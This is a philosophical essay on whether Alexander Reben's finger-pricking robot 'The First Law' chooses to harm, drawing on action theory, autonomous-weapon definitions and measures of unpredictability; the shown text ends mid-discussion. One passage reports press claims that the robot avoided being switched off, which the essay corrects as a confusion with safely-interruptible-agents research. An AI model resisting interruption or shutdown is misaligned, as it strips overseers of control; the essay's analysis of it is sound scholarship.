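# When a machine's harm is the machine's own choice: triggers, decisions and unpredictability to the designer

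## A robot built to hurt people unpredictably, and the question it raises

The philosophy of action studies how the things somebody does differ from the things that merely happen. One of its questions is whether a machine can choose to do harm, or only ever carries out what its makers, its users or chance have determined. The question matters in practice because law and everyday morality treat chosen harm very differently from an accident, and engineers now build machines, such as self-driving cars, whose behaviour they cannot always foresee.

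In 2016 Alexander Reben, an artist and roboticist in Berkeley, California, built a robot that sometimes pricks a finger placed under it. He named it The First Law, after the rule in Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround" that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Reben says that his robot decides whether to hurt people, that he cannot predict what it will decide, and that this sets it apart from a land mine, which merely goes off.

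### The machine and its program

The robot is a modest piece of engineering. Reben reused the metal arm design from his earlier automatic head-scratcher, which massaged people's scalps with a wire brush, and put a needle on the end. According to NDTV's *This robot chose to injure the man who built it*, a reprint of a Washington Post report, the base is no larger than a sheet of printer paper, and a sensor similar to a laptop's track pad detects the finger. When the arm strikes, it swoops down fast and makes a small hole in the skin. It had pricked about half a dozen people by the time of that report. When the NPR reporter Laura Sydell tried it for KPBS's *A Robot That Harms*, the arm swung past her finger several times before it pricked her. In Kleinman's (2016) BBC article *'Harmful' robot aims to spark AI debate*, as copied on the site of the radio station Citi FM, Reben says the robot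 cost about $200 and took a few days to build. He had no plans to exhibit or sell it.

Few details are public about how the software determines whether to prick someone, which matters more. Placing a finger on the sensor starts a set of software processes that end in either a prick or no prick. The software does not use machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to data instead of following only the rules a programmer wrote. NDTV reported that it is also not as simple as an even coin flip, and when the Post's reporter asked how likely a stab was, Reben answered that he did not know the probability. Someone could still estimate it by testing enough volunteers, but half a dozen pricks are no use without a count of the times the robot did not prick. Reben kept the software simple on purpose. Dormehl, in *An artist built a robot that stabs humans*, quotes him as wanting to show that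 interesting philosophical and ethical trouble can start without advanced AI.

Reporters differed on whether to call the robot's behavior random. Sydell wrote for KPBS that its actions are unpredictable but not random. Terdiman wrote in Fast Company, in *This robot intentionally hurts people and makes them bleed*, that the pinpricks come "randomly", and Slashdot's *Autonomous Robot Intentionally Hurts People To Make Them Bleed* reproduced the passage. None of them describes the algorithm. They may not disagree, since people use "random" both for an outcome in which nobody can see a pattern and for one determined by a physical source of chance, such as electrical noise. A long hidden calculation with no chance in it would look random to an onlooker, and also to its author if he could not work it out in his head.

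Some of the coverage describes a cleverer machine than this. In Mental Floss' *Finger-Pricking Robot Was Designed to Inflict Pain*, the robot sometimes holds off "in order to avoid getting switched off". A WIRED UK article, reposted as *This robot chooses which human victims it wants to inflict pain on*, credits Reben with a research paper on how the robot learned to prevent interruptions. The paper is almost certainly somebody else's. The article's sentences about a human operator pressing a big red button to stop a learning machine match the abstract of *Safely interruptible agents*, which Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford published in 2016. The BBC had mentioned that research alongside Reben's robot as separate work on a "kill switch", and WIRED UK seems to have confused the two. Reben's own web page for the robot, *The First Law*, doesn't mention switching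 off, and the robot's software does not learn, so it could not have learned to avoid it. The mistake matters because a robot that held back its needle to stay switched on would have a goal, which would make the case for calling its behaviour a choice much stronger.

Reben writes on his page that the robot decides whether to injure each person "not in a way the creator can not predict". Read literally, the double negative means that he can predict the decision. The first "not" must be a slip, because he calls the robot's behaviour unpredictable further down the page and told the BBC, the Post and NPR the same thing.

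### Why Reben thinks it decides

The case he makes on *The First Law* proceeds by comparison with machines that already hurt people. A land mine always goes off when someone steps on it, so there is no decision. A radar-operated gun, which shoots at whatever fits a description that its programmers gave it, is basically the same as a mine; Reben's phrase for such systems is "a glorified tripwire". With a drone, a human operator decides to fire. With a running blender the decision belongs to whoever sticks a hand in, and the outcome is certain. His own robot is supposed to differ from all of these because it sometimes does not hurt the person, and nobody can tell beforehand when that will be. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

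1. A device that always fires when something trips it decides nothing. (This covers the mine and the radar gun.)
2. Where a person settles whether the harm happens, the decision is that person's. (This covers the drone and the blender.)
3. When a finger trips The First Law, the robot sometimes strikes and sometimes does not, and no person settles which.
4. Its creator cannot predict which it will do.
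5. Therefore The First Law decides.

Reben does not number his steps, and he leaves the last part of premise 3 for the reader to supply. According to premises 1 and 2, a machine can fall short of deciding in two ways, and according to premises 3 and 4, The First Law does not fall short in either. To reach his conclusion, Reben also needs a principle he leaves out, roughly that a device has decided if its response varies, nobody picks the response, and its maker cannot foresee it.

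Unpredictability matters here in two ways. It keeps Reben from being the one who decides, because if he knew exactly which fingers his machine would prick, it would look very much as if he had picked them. It is also evidence that some deciding happens inside the machine. The blender comparison fits less well, because anyone who puts a finger under The First Law does so knowingly, just as with a blender, and the only difference Reben mentions is that the blender's result is certain. A Slashdot reader thought that the finger's owner should take a fair part of the responsibility because they knowingly put it there.

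Reben also claims that the robot breaks Asimov's law "autonomously and intentionally". The word "intentionally" goes beyond the five steps, which are about choosing between two outcomes and do not mention aiming to injure.

Critics quickly attacked the missing principle. The blog Geeks Are Sexy suspected that the robot was simply acting at random and asked whether a random action counts as a decision. On Slashdot, one reader called it a very elaborate bear trap. Another imagined a gun triggered by a string across a walkway, which often fails to fire because nobody pulled the string tight enough. That reader's point was about who is to blame, but the example also bears on premises 3 and 4, because the gun fires only sometimes, no one chooses when, and its builder can't predict it. If The First Law decides, a defender of Reben has to either explain why the badly strung gun doesn't decide or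 accept that it does.

Paul Ducklin, commenting in 2018 under an article from the security company Sophos, thought Reben's claim was self-contradictory. He argued that if the outcome is truly unpredictable, it must be random, and so it isn't a decision in the sense Reben intends. Reben could partly answer this, because he claims only that he himself cannot predict the robot, not that it is unpredictable in principle.

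### Cause, action, choice and responsibility

People who argue over whether the robot "did it" are often arguing about different questions: whether the machine caused the harm, whether it acted, whether it chose, and whether it is responsible. Answering yes to one of these does not imply a yes to the next.

The needle clearly caused the injury. Philosophers sometimes use "agent" for anything that brings about a change in something else, and in that sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, agency is virtually everywhere. This sense includes the mine and the blender, so it doesn't help distinguish Reben's robot from a mine.

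In the narrower sense that philosophers usually have in mind, acting requires an intention, a state of aiming at a result that explains why the agent did what it did. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson gave this idea its standard form around 1960. On their view, an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. Suppose someone turns on a light and so alerts a burglar they did not know was there. This single event is intentional as "turning on the light" and unintentional as "alerting the burglar", but alerting the burglar still counts as something the person did, because turning on the light was intentional. Anscombe and Davidson tied intention closely to reasons. The person flips the switch because they want light and believe the switch will provide it. Davidson added that the desire and belief must cause the movement, and later writers have worked hard to specify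 the right kind of causation.

So for The First Law, we have to ask whether the fall of the arm is intentional under any description, such as "lowering the needle", "hurting this person" or "breaking Asimov's law". Dormehl rejected the last description because nobody ever taught the robot the law. He added that the robot was no more trying to hurt anyone than Apple Maps was when it directed drivers across an airport taxiway in Fairbanks, Alaska. Some philosophers, however, hold that simple organisms are agents even though they have no beliefs or desires in the full sense. If such a basic kind of agency exists, a critic cannot rule out the robot's agency just because it has no beliefs.

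To choose, or decide, is to settle on one option among several. If The First Law runs a fixed program and draws on no source of chance, then its program and its state when the finger arrives leave only one thing it can do, even if Reben has no idea what that is. Determinism is the general thesis that a system's complete state and its laws fix everything it will do. One Slashdot reader objected to calling the robot autonomous because every step it takes is hardwired. Another replied that if humans have no free will, they are not autonomous either.

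That reply touches an old dispute about whether free will is possible if determinism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* reproduces Peter van Inwagen's argument that, if determinism is true, human acts are the consequences of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Since neither is up to us, he concluded, our acts are not up to us either. Compatibilists resist this conclusion. The encyclopedia's *Compatibilism* (2004) defines their thesis as the view that free will is compatible with determinism. Thomas Hobbes and David Hume held that people are free when they do as they choose and nothing forces or prevents them, and that a fixed past does not take this freedom away. Their critics answer that a victim of brainwashing may also do as he chooses, so freedom must require something more. Compatibilists have since tried to explain what else it requires.

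A compatibilist, then, will judge whether a machine chooses by the kind of process that fixes what it does, and will not deny that it chooses merely because its program does the fixing. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, in The Gradient, takes up Bertram Malle and Matthias Scheutz's suggestion that robots would display choice and intentional action if they could acquire information about the world and use it to guide their actions in accord with their goals. The First Law acquires a little information, since its sensor registers a finger, but whether it has a goal is much harder to say.

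Moral responsibility requires still more. A morally responsible agent can be praised or blamed for an act, and many agents cannot. The philosopher Meghan Griffith cites dogs, cats and very young children, who clearly have desires and motives but probably lack the intellectual capacities that moral agency requires. A toddler who bites has done something, and may well have chosen to do it, but few people would blame the toddler as they would an adult. A machine might be in the same position. The criminal lawyers Gless, Silverman and Weigend similarly argue in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* that present robots are not suitable for punishment, mainly because they cannot conceive of themselves as morally responsible. People who knowingly use a robot to hurt others, however, are liable for an intentional crime.

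Even if the machine makes a choice, its maker is still responsible. A Slashdot reader compared the case to hiring a killer, who chooses to kill but whose client is still guilty of murder. Reben told the Post that he clearly programmed the robot and that people can easily hold him responsible, but he thought a system built by many people and corporations together would be a harder case. Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, also held him responsible, in remarks to Fast Company that TechWorm's *This robot can intentionally hurt people and make them bleed* retells. She added that the less people can anticipate a robot's behavior, the less "intentional" the harm is, and suggested that such robots might come to resemble animals in this respect. She was presumably thinking of the intentions of the humans involved. Her remark gives a reason to consider an unforeseen prick less fully Reben's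 doing, but it leaves open whether the prick is therefore more the robot's doing.

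## What separates a trigger from a decision

Reben uses regularity to distinguish a decision from a trigger, which is an event that sets off a response already built into a device. By this test, a mine that goes off at every footstep decides nothing, and the premise is plausible for a mine on a path. His second premise, that the decision belongs to any person who settles whether the harm happens, is plausible for a drone with a pilot at the controls. Both premises are less plausible when applied across a series of devices that runs from a pressure plate to a drone that picks its own target.

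### From a pressure plate to a drone

A pressure mine responds to a single condition. It explodes if the pressure on its plate reaches a threshold, and otherwise does nothing. An ordinary anti-tank mine needs well over 100 kilograms on its plate, so most people can walk across one unharmed. Reben could fairly answer that the walker never tripped it. But if "tripping" a device means meeting all the conditions for its response, then any machine that runs on fixed rules responds every time something trips it, however elaborate the rules are. A chess program without a source of chance always plays the same move from the same position and settings. So either premise 1 implies that no such machine ever decides, including Reben's own robot if its software contains no chance, or he needs some other way to distinguish the mine from the chess program.

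Suppose corrosion has loosened a contact in the mine, so that a footstep sets it off only six times in ten. Nobody chooses which footsteps are fatal, and the manufacturer cannot predict them. Reben thinks his robot is different because it sometimes leaves a finger alone. By that standard, the mine would gain the ability to decide when its contact corroded and lose it when a technician cleaned the contact.

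Corrosion that makes a landmine fail four times in ten has added either an element of chance or another condition for firing, such as that the foot must land squarely. In those four cases the firing process starts but does not finish, and nothing in the mine decides against firing. A person who refrains from hitting someone could have done it and decided not to, whereas the mine has only failed to fire, like a pistol that jams.

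A response can also be completely regular and still be a decision. A judge who turns down every bribe for thirty years is entirely predictable but has still decided each time. Varying the response is therefore neither necessary nor enough for a decision, so the difference between a trigger and a decision has to lie in what happens between the input and the response.

Unlike either mine, a thermostat responds in a way that changes its own input. Suppose it switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. The heating changes the temperature that the thermostat reads, and when the thermostat does nothing, we can explain this by a result, that the room is already warm. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow used the word "teleological", meaning directed at an end, for behaviour that feedback steers in this way. The thermostat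 therefore has a goal in a thin sense, but it has no options. It compares a reading with a number, and each result of the comparison leads to one response.

Some anti-tank mines classify vehicles. The American M93 Hornet detects approaching vehicles with acoustic and seismic sensors, classifies them using a stored model of what its targets sound like, and launches a warhead at a suitable one from up to about 100 metres away. Its rule is much the same as a pressure mine's. It scores how well the signal matches the stored profile and fires if the score reaches a threshold, and in a pressure mine the score is simply weight. But the stored model makes misidentification possible. A pressure mine that kills a child has not misidentified the child, because it doesn't classify what sets it off. If a classifying mine fires at a school bus with a heavy diesel engine, it has misidentified the bus by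 a standard that still comes from the people who wrote the profile.

A drone that picks its own target can also compare options. With three vehicles in view, its software might score each one and attack the highest, so whether it attacks one vehicle depends on how the other two score. The international lawyer Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that "select" ordinarily means choosing some alternatives over others, using criteria that distinguish them. Many weapons that people describe as selecting targets do less than that. According to Sari, the usual working assumption is that an autonomous weapon matches sensor data against a profile that its operators defined beforehand. A drone that attacks the first object to match works like a flying mine that classifies what it detects, because it doesn't compare targets.

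It is hard to establish how far real drones go beyond matching. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the aim as a machine that takes a goal and works out its own route, target and manner of attack. The paper says that nobody has fielded this in full, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Small Wars Journal (2026) relays a claim by the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that drones in one test had full authority to select and kill targets without human oversight. Kyiv has not confirmed this claim.

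The drone is also a problem for premise 2, which assumes that there is one thing to settle and one party who settles it. That is true of a remotely piloted drone. But suppose an operator orders this drone to find and destroy tanks in a certain valley. The operator has settled that it will attack tanks there, and the drone settles which tank, so anyone who asks who decided must say which of the two choices they mean. Sari asks whether "target selection" covers the operator's choice of a category, the machine's search for an instance of it, or both, and concludes that selection is never wholly automated, even in a genuinely autonomous weapon.

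Reben's robot, The First Law, seems to belong near the faulty mine in this series. No published account of its software describes a stored model of the person or a comparison of the consequences of pricking and not pricking. As for a goal, Reben's page *The First Law* is where he contrasts the robot with weapons made to kill and raises the wrong of injuring "for no purpose". The main difference from the faulty mine is that Reben deliberately made the robot's behavior vary.

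### What sets a device off and what wired it that way

That difference concerns how the device came to be as it is, and the philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of action on such differences. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he distinguished two kinds of cause that can answer the question "Why did it do that?" A triggering cause explains why the response happened now, while a structuring cause explains why the device responds to that event in that way and not in some other.

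In a later essay Dretske gave the example of a terrorist who wires a bomb to the ignition of a general's car. Days later the general turns the key and dies. Turning the key is the triggering cause of the explosion, and the terrorist's work is the structuring cause, because it explains why turning the key set off a bomb instead of just starting the engine. People who want to know who killed the general are asking about the structuring cause. The same distinction applies to a land mine. The footstep explains when the mine explodes, and the work of the people who designed and laid it explains why a footstep there causes an explosion.

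Dretske thought this distinction could show when a system's own internal states explain its behaviour as reasons do. A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the temperature changes, so the strip's shape carries information about the room. An engineer connected the strip to the furnace because it carries that information. But the information explains the wiring only because the engineer knew about it and wanted a warm house.

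Dretske argued that learning requires no such outsider. In *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999), he described a bird that eats a monarch butterfly, becomes sick, and afterwards avoids anything that looks like one. Before the meal, seeing that wing pattern already produced some internal state in the bird. The meal connected that state to avoidance because the state had occurred in the presence of butterflies that make birds sick. The state now controls the bird's movements because of what it indicates, and nobody had to understand this and arrange it. For Dretske, this is where an animal begins to act for its own reasons. He did not extend the point to instincts. Natural selection explains why birds with a certain innate circuit are common, but he thought the bird's genes, not selection, explain why the circuit in a particular bird is connected as it is.

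The account gives a fairly clear result for The First Law. A finger on the sensor triggers the software, and if the software runs on chance or a hidden calculation, that also helps explain why the arm comes down on this occasion. But a finger can lead to a needle at all because Reben built the robot that way. This remains true even though he didn't foresee a particular prick, just as the terrorist is still the one who wired the car despite not knowing when the general would drive it.

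One objection to Dretske's account is that it treats identical copies differently. Suppose engineers train a single drone by trial and error until it avoids decoys, then load the resulting software into a thousand others at the factory. All of them respond to a decoy in the same way and through the same calculation. Yet Dretske's account oddly implies that only the original avoids decoys for reasons of its own, because only the original acquired its wiring through its own successes and failures. Somebody installed the wiring in the others, as somebody installed the thermostat's strip. Daniel Dennett made a related objection in *Ways of Establishing Harmony* (1991), where he saw no difference in kind between learning, natural selection and engineering as ways of fitting a system's responses to what its states indicate.

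A defender of Dretske can reply that history often matters even when present structure is the same, as with a perfect forgery that differs from a real banknote only in its origin. This is reasonable for questions about where a purpose came from. It is less convincing on whether a machine is settling anything now, since two machines that compare options in the same way are surely both comparing them, whatever their histories. Dretske's distinction therefore helps most in tracing whose purposes a device serves. A learned origin looks like evidence that a choice is the machine's own, but not a requirement for it.

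### Behaviour that looks deliberate

Watching a system in its normal surroundings can mislead us about how it presently works. The standard example is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*, which Dennett emphasised in *Elbow Room* (1984), taking the story from Dean Wooldridge's *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963). The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in, comes out again and pulls the cricket inside. To an onlooker, she seems to be checking that the nest is in order before bringing the cricket in.

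An experimenter can move the cricket a few inches while the wasp is inside her burrow. When she comes out, she drags the cricket back to the entrance and goes in to inspect the burrow again. If the experimenter moves the cricket again, she inspects again. In Wooldridge's telling, one wasp repeated this forty times without ever taking the cricket straight in. The cricket's position at the entrance appears to trigger the inspection, and what she finds on one inspection has no effect on the next.

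The philosopher Fred Keijzer, in *The Sphex Story* (2013), traced the wasp anecdote to the nineteenth-century naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who also saw some wasps give up the routine after two or three repetitions and drag the cricket directly inside. The wasp is therefore weak evidence about insects in general. The experiment's method is still good, because the experimenter changes the circumstances so that the usual response no longer serves any purpose, then checks whether the response changes.

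The devices in the series would get different results on such a test. A recording of a tank played through a loudspeaker might well set off a classifying mine, and do so repeatedly if the mine could reload. A drone that compared its options might strike once in response to the recording, then give that target a lower score if its software tracked strikes that hit nothing. Reben's robot could pass a small version of the test if it responded to something about the person, such as whether they had already bled, but no report suggests that it does. Passing the test would still not amount to acting for reasons, which requires more than flexibility.

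### Where official definitions draw the line

Governments have had to define autonomous weapons in order to regulate them. The US definition is in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator. In June 2026, CSIS reports, a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days.

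The test in the directive's 2023 definition is whether a human still has to do anything after activation, even though "select" sounds like a word for deciding. On a loose reading, a pressure mine passes. Al Qubaisi (2025), in *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI*, uses nearly the same formula and counts mines among the systems it covers. A separate clause in the directive exempts mines by name, along with unguided munitions and unexploded ordnance. Yet the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* says that mines may be regarded as rudimentary autonomous weapons, because they are set off by a person or vehicle rather than by an operator's decision. The exemption therefore settles which office's procedures apply to mines but leaves open whether they select anything.

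The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also refers to selecting targets without human intervention, but its 2021 explanation describes the mechanism in more detail. After a person activates the weapon, it "triggers a strike in response to information from the environment", which it receives through sensors and matches to a generalised target profile. The user does not choose the specific target and may not know what it will be. This wording does not require the machine to make a decision. A pressure mine fits it, with weight as the profile, and the ICRC has itself called mines rudimentary autonomous weapons. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, the same words that the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines uses to define those mines.

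States at the United Nations have been negotiating a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. Under the draft, a system still counts if a human has set the target's parameters. The chair had put the word "identify" back in for this draft, according to the *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks.

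The expert group agreed on a final report in September 2026. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes it as a non-binding text that the treaty's 128 member states reached by consensus. Before its adoption, the chair put on record how the group understood paragraph 25's definition. According to a United Nations machine transcript, he said that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on the purpose it was designed for. He also distinguished a particular formation chosen by the personnel planning the attack from a category of targets within which the system itself determines which objects to attack. A system that works within a category can still meet the definition. The category case is close to the division of labour between the operator and the drone in the valley, and it requires rather more than a trigger, since the machine must determine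 something that the humans left open. But a system can do that by matching objects to a profile one at a time, and the text does not require it to weigh alternatives or have a goal of its own.

Its effect on mines is less clear. Neither the December draft nor the chair's statement mentions them, and the draft left room for excluding "certain types of systems" later. A classifying anti-tank mine seems to fall within paragraph 25 as the chair read it. A pressure mine does only if reaching a threshold weight counts as identifying a target, which stretches the meaning of "identifying". States have had little need to settle the matter, because the convention already has a protocol on mines. They also have time to revise the wording. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a review conference in November 2026 gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument,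 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

All these definitions require that no human decides at the moment of attack. Reben needs the machine to decide, which the absence of a human decision does not establish, because when a buried mine explodes there may be no decision at all. The people who want strict rules do not treat unpredictability as a sign that a weapon decides either. The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons because their users cannot limit the effects, and its working paper supported a requirement in the draft report that autonomous weapons be predictable and explainable. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version dropped its references to predictability and explainability.

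## The ways a machine can be unpredictable to its maker

Reben rests his case on being unable to predict his robot, and governments worry about weapons that their users cannot predict. A machine can be unpredictable for several different reasons, which three imaginary needle robots help to tell apart. Each stands in a gallery with its needle above a slot and pricks about 30 of every 100 visitors who put a finger in.

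The random-source robot contains a speck of radioactive material and a detector. When a finger arrives, the arm strikes if the detector registers a decay within a set interval, which happens 30 per cent of the time.

The formula robot has no source of chance. When a finger arrives, its program reads the time in milliseconds since midnight, squares that number, and takes the eighth and ninth digits of the result. If they form a number below 30, the arm strikes. A finger that lands 58.407 seconds after 14:31 gives the reading 52,318,407. The square of that has 71 as its eighth and ninth digits, so the arm stays up. A finger that lands three milliseconds later gives 02, so the needle strikes it.

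The makers of the learned-aim robot gave it a camera, a microphone and a learning program, and let it practise on several thousand volunteers instead of writing a rule for when it should strike. The program strengthened the settings that led to a loud gasp and weakened those that led to a strike without one. The arm now comes down when the camera picture resembles those that came before loud gasps in training, which happens with about 30 visitors in 100. The robot aims to make people gasp, at least in the thin sense in which a thermostat aims to keep a room warm.

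Counting only the pricks would show no difference between the three. Zhou, Casares and colleagues make a similar point in *Predictable artificial intelligence* with six imaginary self-driving systems that perform equally well on average. For one system, a passenger can predict failures fairly well from how winding the road is. Two others fail in no pattern that simple facts about bends and fog would reveal.

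### Measuring what the maker does not know

Information theory has a measure of what that passenger gains. Let A stand for what the arm does on some occasion, and K for what a predictor knows beforehand. The uncertainty about A that the predictor still has, given K, is the conditional entropy, which mathematicians write as H(A|K). If the predictor's knowledge supports a probability p that the arm will strike, the uncertainty on that occasion is

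−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and H(A|K) is the average of this over all occasions. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has one bit of uncertainty, and a certain outcome has none. For a 30 per cent chance, the sum is 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.7 × 0.51, or about 0.88 bits. (Zhou and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.61 for the same odds.)

All three robots start at 0.88 bits for someone who knows only how often they strike. They come apart as the predictor learns more.

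| What the predictor knows when the finger arrives | Random-source robot | Formula robot | Learned-aim robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overall rate | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits |
| The rate and the full program | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits |
| The program and the exact clock reading or camera picture | 0.88 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The formula robot's code alone is not much help in predicting whether the needle will come down, because nobody knows to the millisecond when a visitor's finger will land. Even a maker who knew the second in which it would land would face a thousand possible readings, about 300 of which bring the needle down. A maker who knew both the code and the exact reading could predict the result with certainty.

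Partial knowledge also makes a machine less unpredictable to its maker. Suppose the makers of the learned-aim robot notice that it strikes 80 per cent of visitors who are looking away and 5 per cent of those who are watching the needle, and that a third of visitors look away. The overall rate is still 30 per cent, but a maker who can see where each visitor is looking has an average uncertainty of 0.43 bits, about half of what it would be without that information.

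So calling a machine unpredictable makes little sense without saying to whom. If KPBS was right that the actions of The First Law are unpredictable but not random, it is closest to the formula robot, and Reben could in principle have worked out each prick from the code and the right readings. A failure to predict can also be the predictor's fault. Zhou and colleagues describe experiments in which Dreyfuss and Raux asked people to forecast whether an AI system would succeed at various tasks. The participants' average error score was about 0.25, the score anyone would get by answering "50 per cent" every time, whereas a well-calibrated predictor scored 0.15.

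### Chance, small differences and learning

Only the random-source robot would stay unpredictable however much its maker knew. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, nothing about an atom determines in advance when it will decay, so the maker has not overlooked anything. Statisticians call this uncertainty aleatoric, and they call uncertainty that better information could remove epistemic. Many devices called random have only the epistemic kind. A music player, for example, usually shuffles songs by running a formula on a starting number, much as the formula robot does.

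In many physical systems the missing information is very hard to get because small differences in the starting state grow into large ones, which scientists call chaos. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the roughly 10²⁵ air molecules in an office, each of which follows a path that becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. A slight error about where one molecule is heading grows with each collision. If an error doubles at every step, forecasting ten steps further ahead takes a measurement about a thousand times finer. A robot that struck according to the swirl of air around its needle could therefore be fully deterministic and still be unpredictable to its maker, because none of the maker's instruments could measure the air finely enough.

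Learning makes a machine unpredictable in another way. The makers of the learned-aim robot chose the camera, the training procedure and what counted as success, but they did not choose the rule that training produced. That rule consists of a very large number of numerical settings, and the makers can print out every one without seeing that the robot targets people who are looking away. They can discover this by testing, and they can predict a single strike by running a copy of the software on the same camera picture. But the makers of the other two robots know the rule and lack only a fact about the occasion, while the makers of this one may not know its rule either.

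### A robot that does the opposite of its prediction

The zeros in the table assume that a predictor can work out everything that follows from what it knows. Real predictors have limited time. The physicist Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, used a classic argument from computer science to show that this limit matters even for a fully deterministic machine. Applied to needle robots, the argument runs as follows:

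1. Suppose a company sells a universal predictor. Given any robot's program and a description of the situation, it always gives the right answer, "strike" or "no strike", by the robot's own deadline.
2. An engineer buys a copy and installs it in a new robot.
3. When a finger arrives, the new robot runs the predictor on the new robot's own program and the present situation.
4. If the answer is "strike", the arm stays up. If the answer is "no strike", the arm comes down. Reversing the answer takes almost no time, so the robot still meets its deadline.
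5. The predictor is therefore wrong about this robot, which contradicts the first step. No such predictor can exist.

Lloyd numbers all possible deciding programs and writes f(d, k) for the predictor's answer about program d on problem k. He defines a program g that gives the opposite of f(k, k) on each problem k. Since g is a program, it has its own number, and given that number as its problem, it outputs the opposite of f(g, g). For the predictor to be correct, f(g, g) would have to equal its own opposite, which is impossible. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because the answers f(k, k) lie along the diagonal of a table with programs as rows and problems as columns.

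Alan Turing used the same technique in the 1930s to prove that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Lloyd applies that result to machines without a deadline, so no general method can determine even whether such a machine will reach a decision. If the machine has a deadline, its decision can be predicted, but the prediction sometimes has to take longer than the decision. Lloyd adapts a 1965 proof by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, who showed that roughly the square of the number of steps allowed for the decision is enough to predict it.

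The argument does not depend on chance, so a maker can be unable to predict a machine in time even if its program and surroundings determine everything it does. But the argument shows only that every universal predictor fails on some machine, not that any given robot is hard to predict. The formula robot is easy to predict, and Lloyd himself says that a thermostat is fully predictable to anything more capable. He also says that at a restaurant in Santa Fe he studied the menu at length and always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife knew he would. This fits badly with his broader claim that predicting a decision takes at least as much effort as making it. His wife surely did not simulate his brain, but had noticed a regularity, which is how people usually predict each other.

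The argument is also about steps of computation rather than seconds, so an engineer with a computer a thousand times faster than the robot's can run the contrary robot's whole program, including its copy of the predictor, and have the answer before the arm moves. This works as long as the robot never receives the engineer's answer, since a robot that received it could do the opposite of that too.

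### Computations without a shortcut

Lloyd's argument concerns predictors in general, while Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of a software company, makes a claim about particular systems. An astronomer can calculate where a planet will be in a thousand years without following it through every day in between, but some processes seem to have no such shortcut. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram calls these processes computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to go through almost as many steps as they do. He distinguishes this from chaos, where the predictor lacks exact knowledge of the starting state. An irreducible process is laborious to predict even for someone who knows the starting state and the rules perfectly.

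His examples are mostly cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule produces each new row from the one before. In the automaton he calls rule 30, a cell turns black if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbour is black, or the cell itself or its right neighbour is black. This rule produces a pattern that looks random. A maker could build it into a needle robot by using the clock reading as the first row, running the rule for a million rows, and reading seven cells of the last row as a number from 0 to 127. If the arm strikes whenever the number is below 38, it will prick about 30 visitors in 100. H(A|K) is zero for a maker who has the code and the clock reading, but that maker may still have no quicker way to find out whether the arm will strike than to run the million rows.

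Wolfram argues that if rule 30's computation is as sophisticated as any that human brains or mathematics perform, nothing can predict its result faster than running it. He believes that it is, based on a general principle that he proposed but did not prove. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he concludes from the same principle that AI will not get around computational irreducibility either, since an AI predictor also has to compute.

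A system can be irreducible in its details and still be predictable on a larger scale. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to describe each of the 256 simplest cellular automata more coarsely, by grouping cells into blocks and discarding the detail inside them. They succeeded with 240. In rule 146, for example, the individual cells look random. But if each block of three counts as black only when all three cells are black, the blocks follow a simple rule under which the black regions shrink away. The method worked even on rule 110, the only one of the 256 that they knew to be provably irreducible, but the predictable coarse version they give is trivial. It captures only the fact that one pattern of five cells never appears after the start. They found no coarse description for the remaining sixteen, including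 rule 30.

### The cook in the apartment

Wolfram thought that irreducibility explains why human will appears free even though the brain presumably follows definite laws. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that a will may appear free without being free. In *Free Agency and Determinism* (2023), the physicists Krumm and Müller accept the objection and look for a property that bears more directly on whether an act comes from the agent.

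In one thought experiment, a cook called John chooses his breakfast each morning from thousands of dishes. On some days he thinks of his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Suppose physics is deterministic, and one evening scientists scan John and his apartment perfectly, put the data in a computer, and lock the computer in a safe. The computer simulates the night and the morning, and the simulated John makes the omelette. The scientists then tell John that his thoughts this morning made no difference, because the contents of the safe depended only on the state of his apartment the night before.

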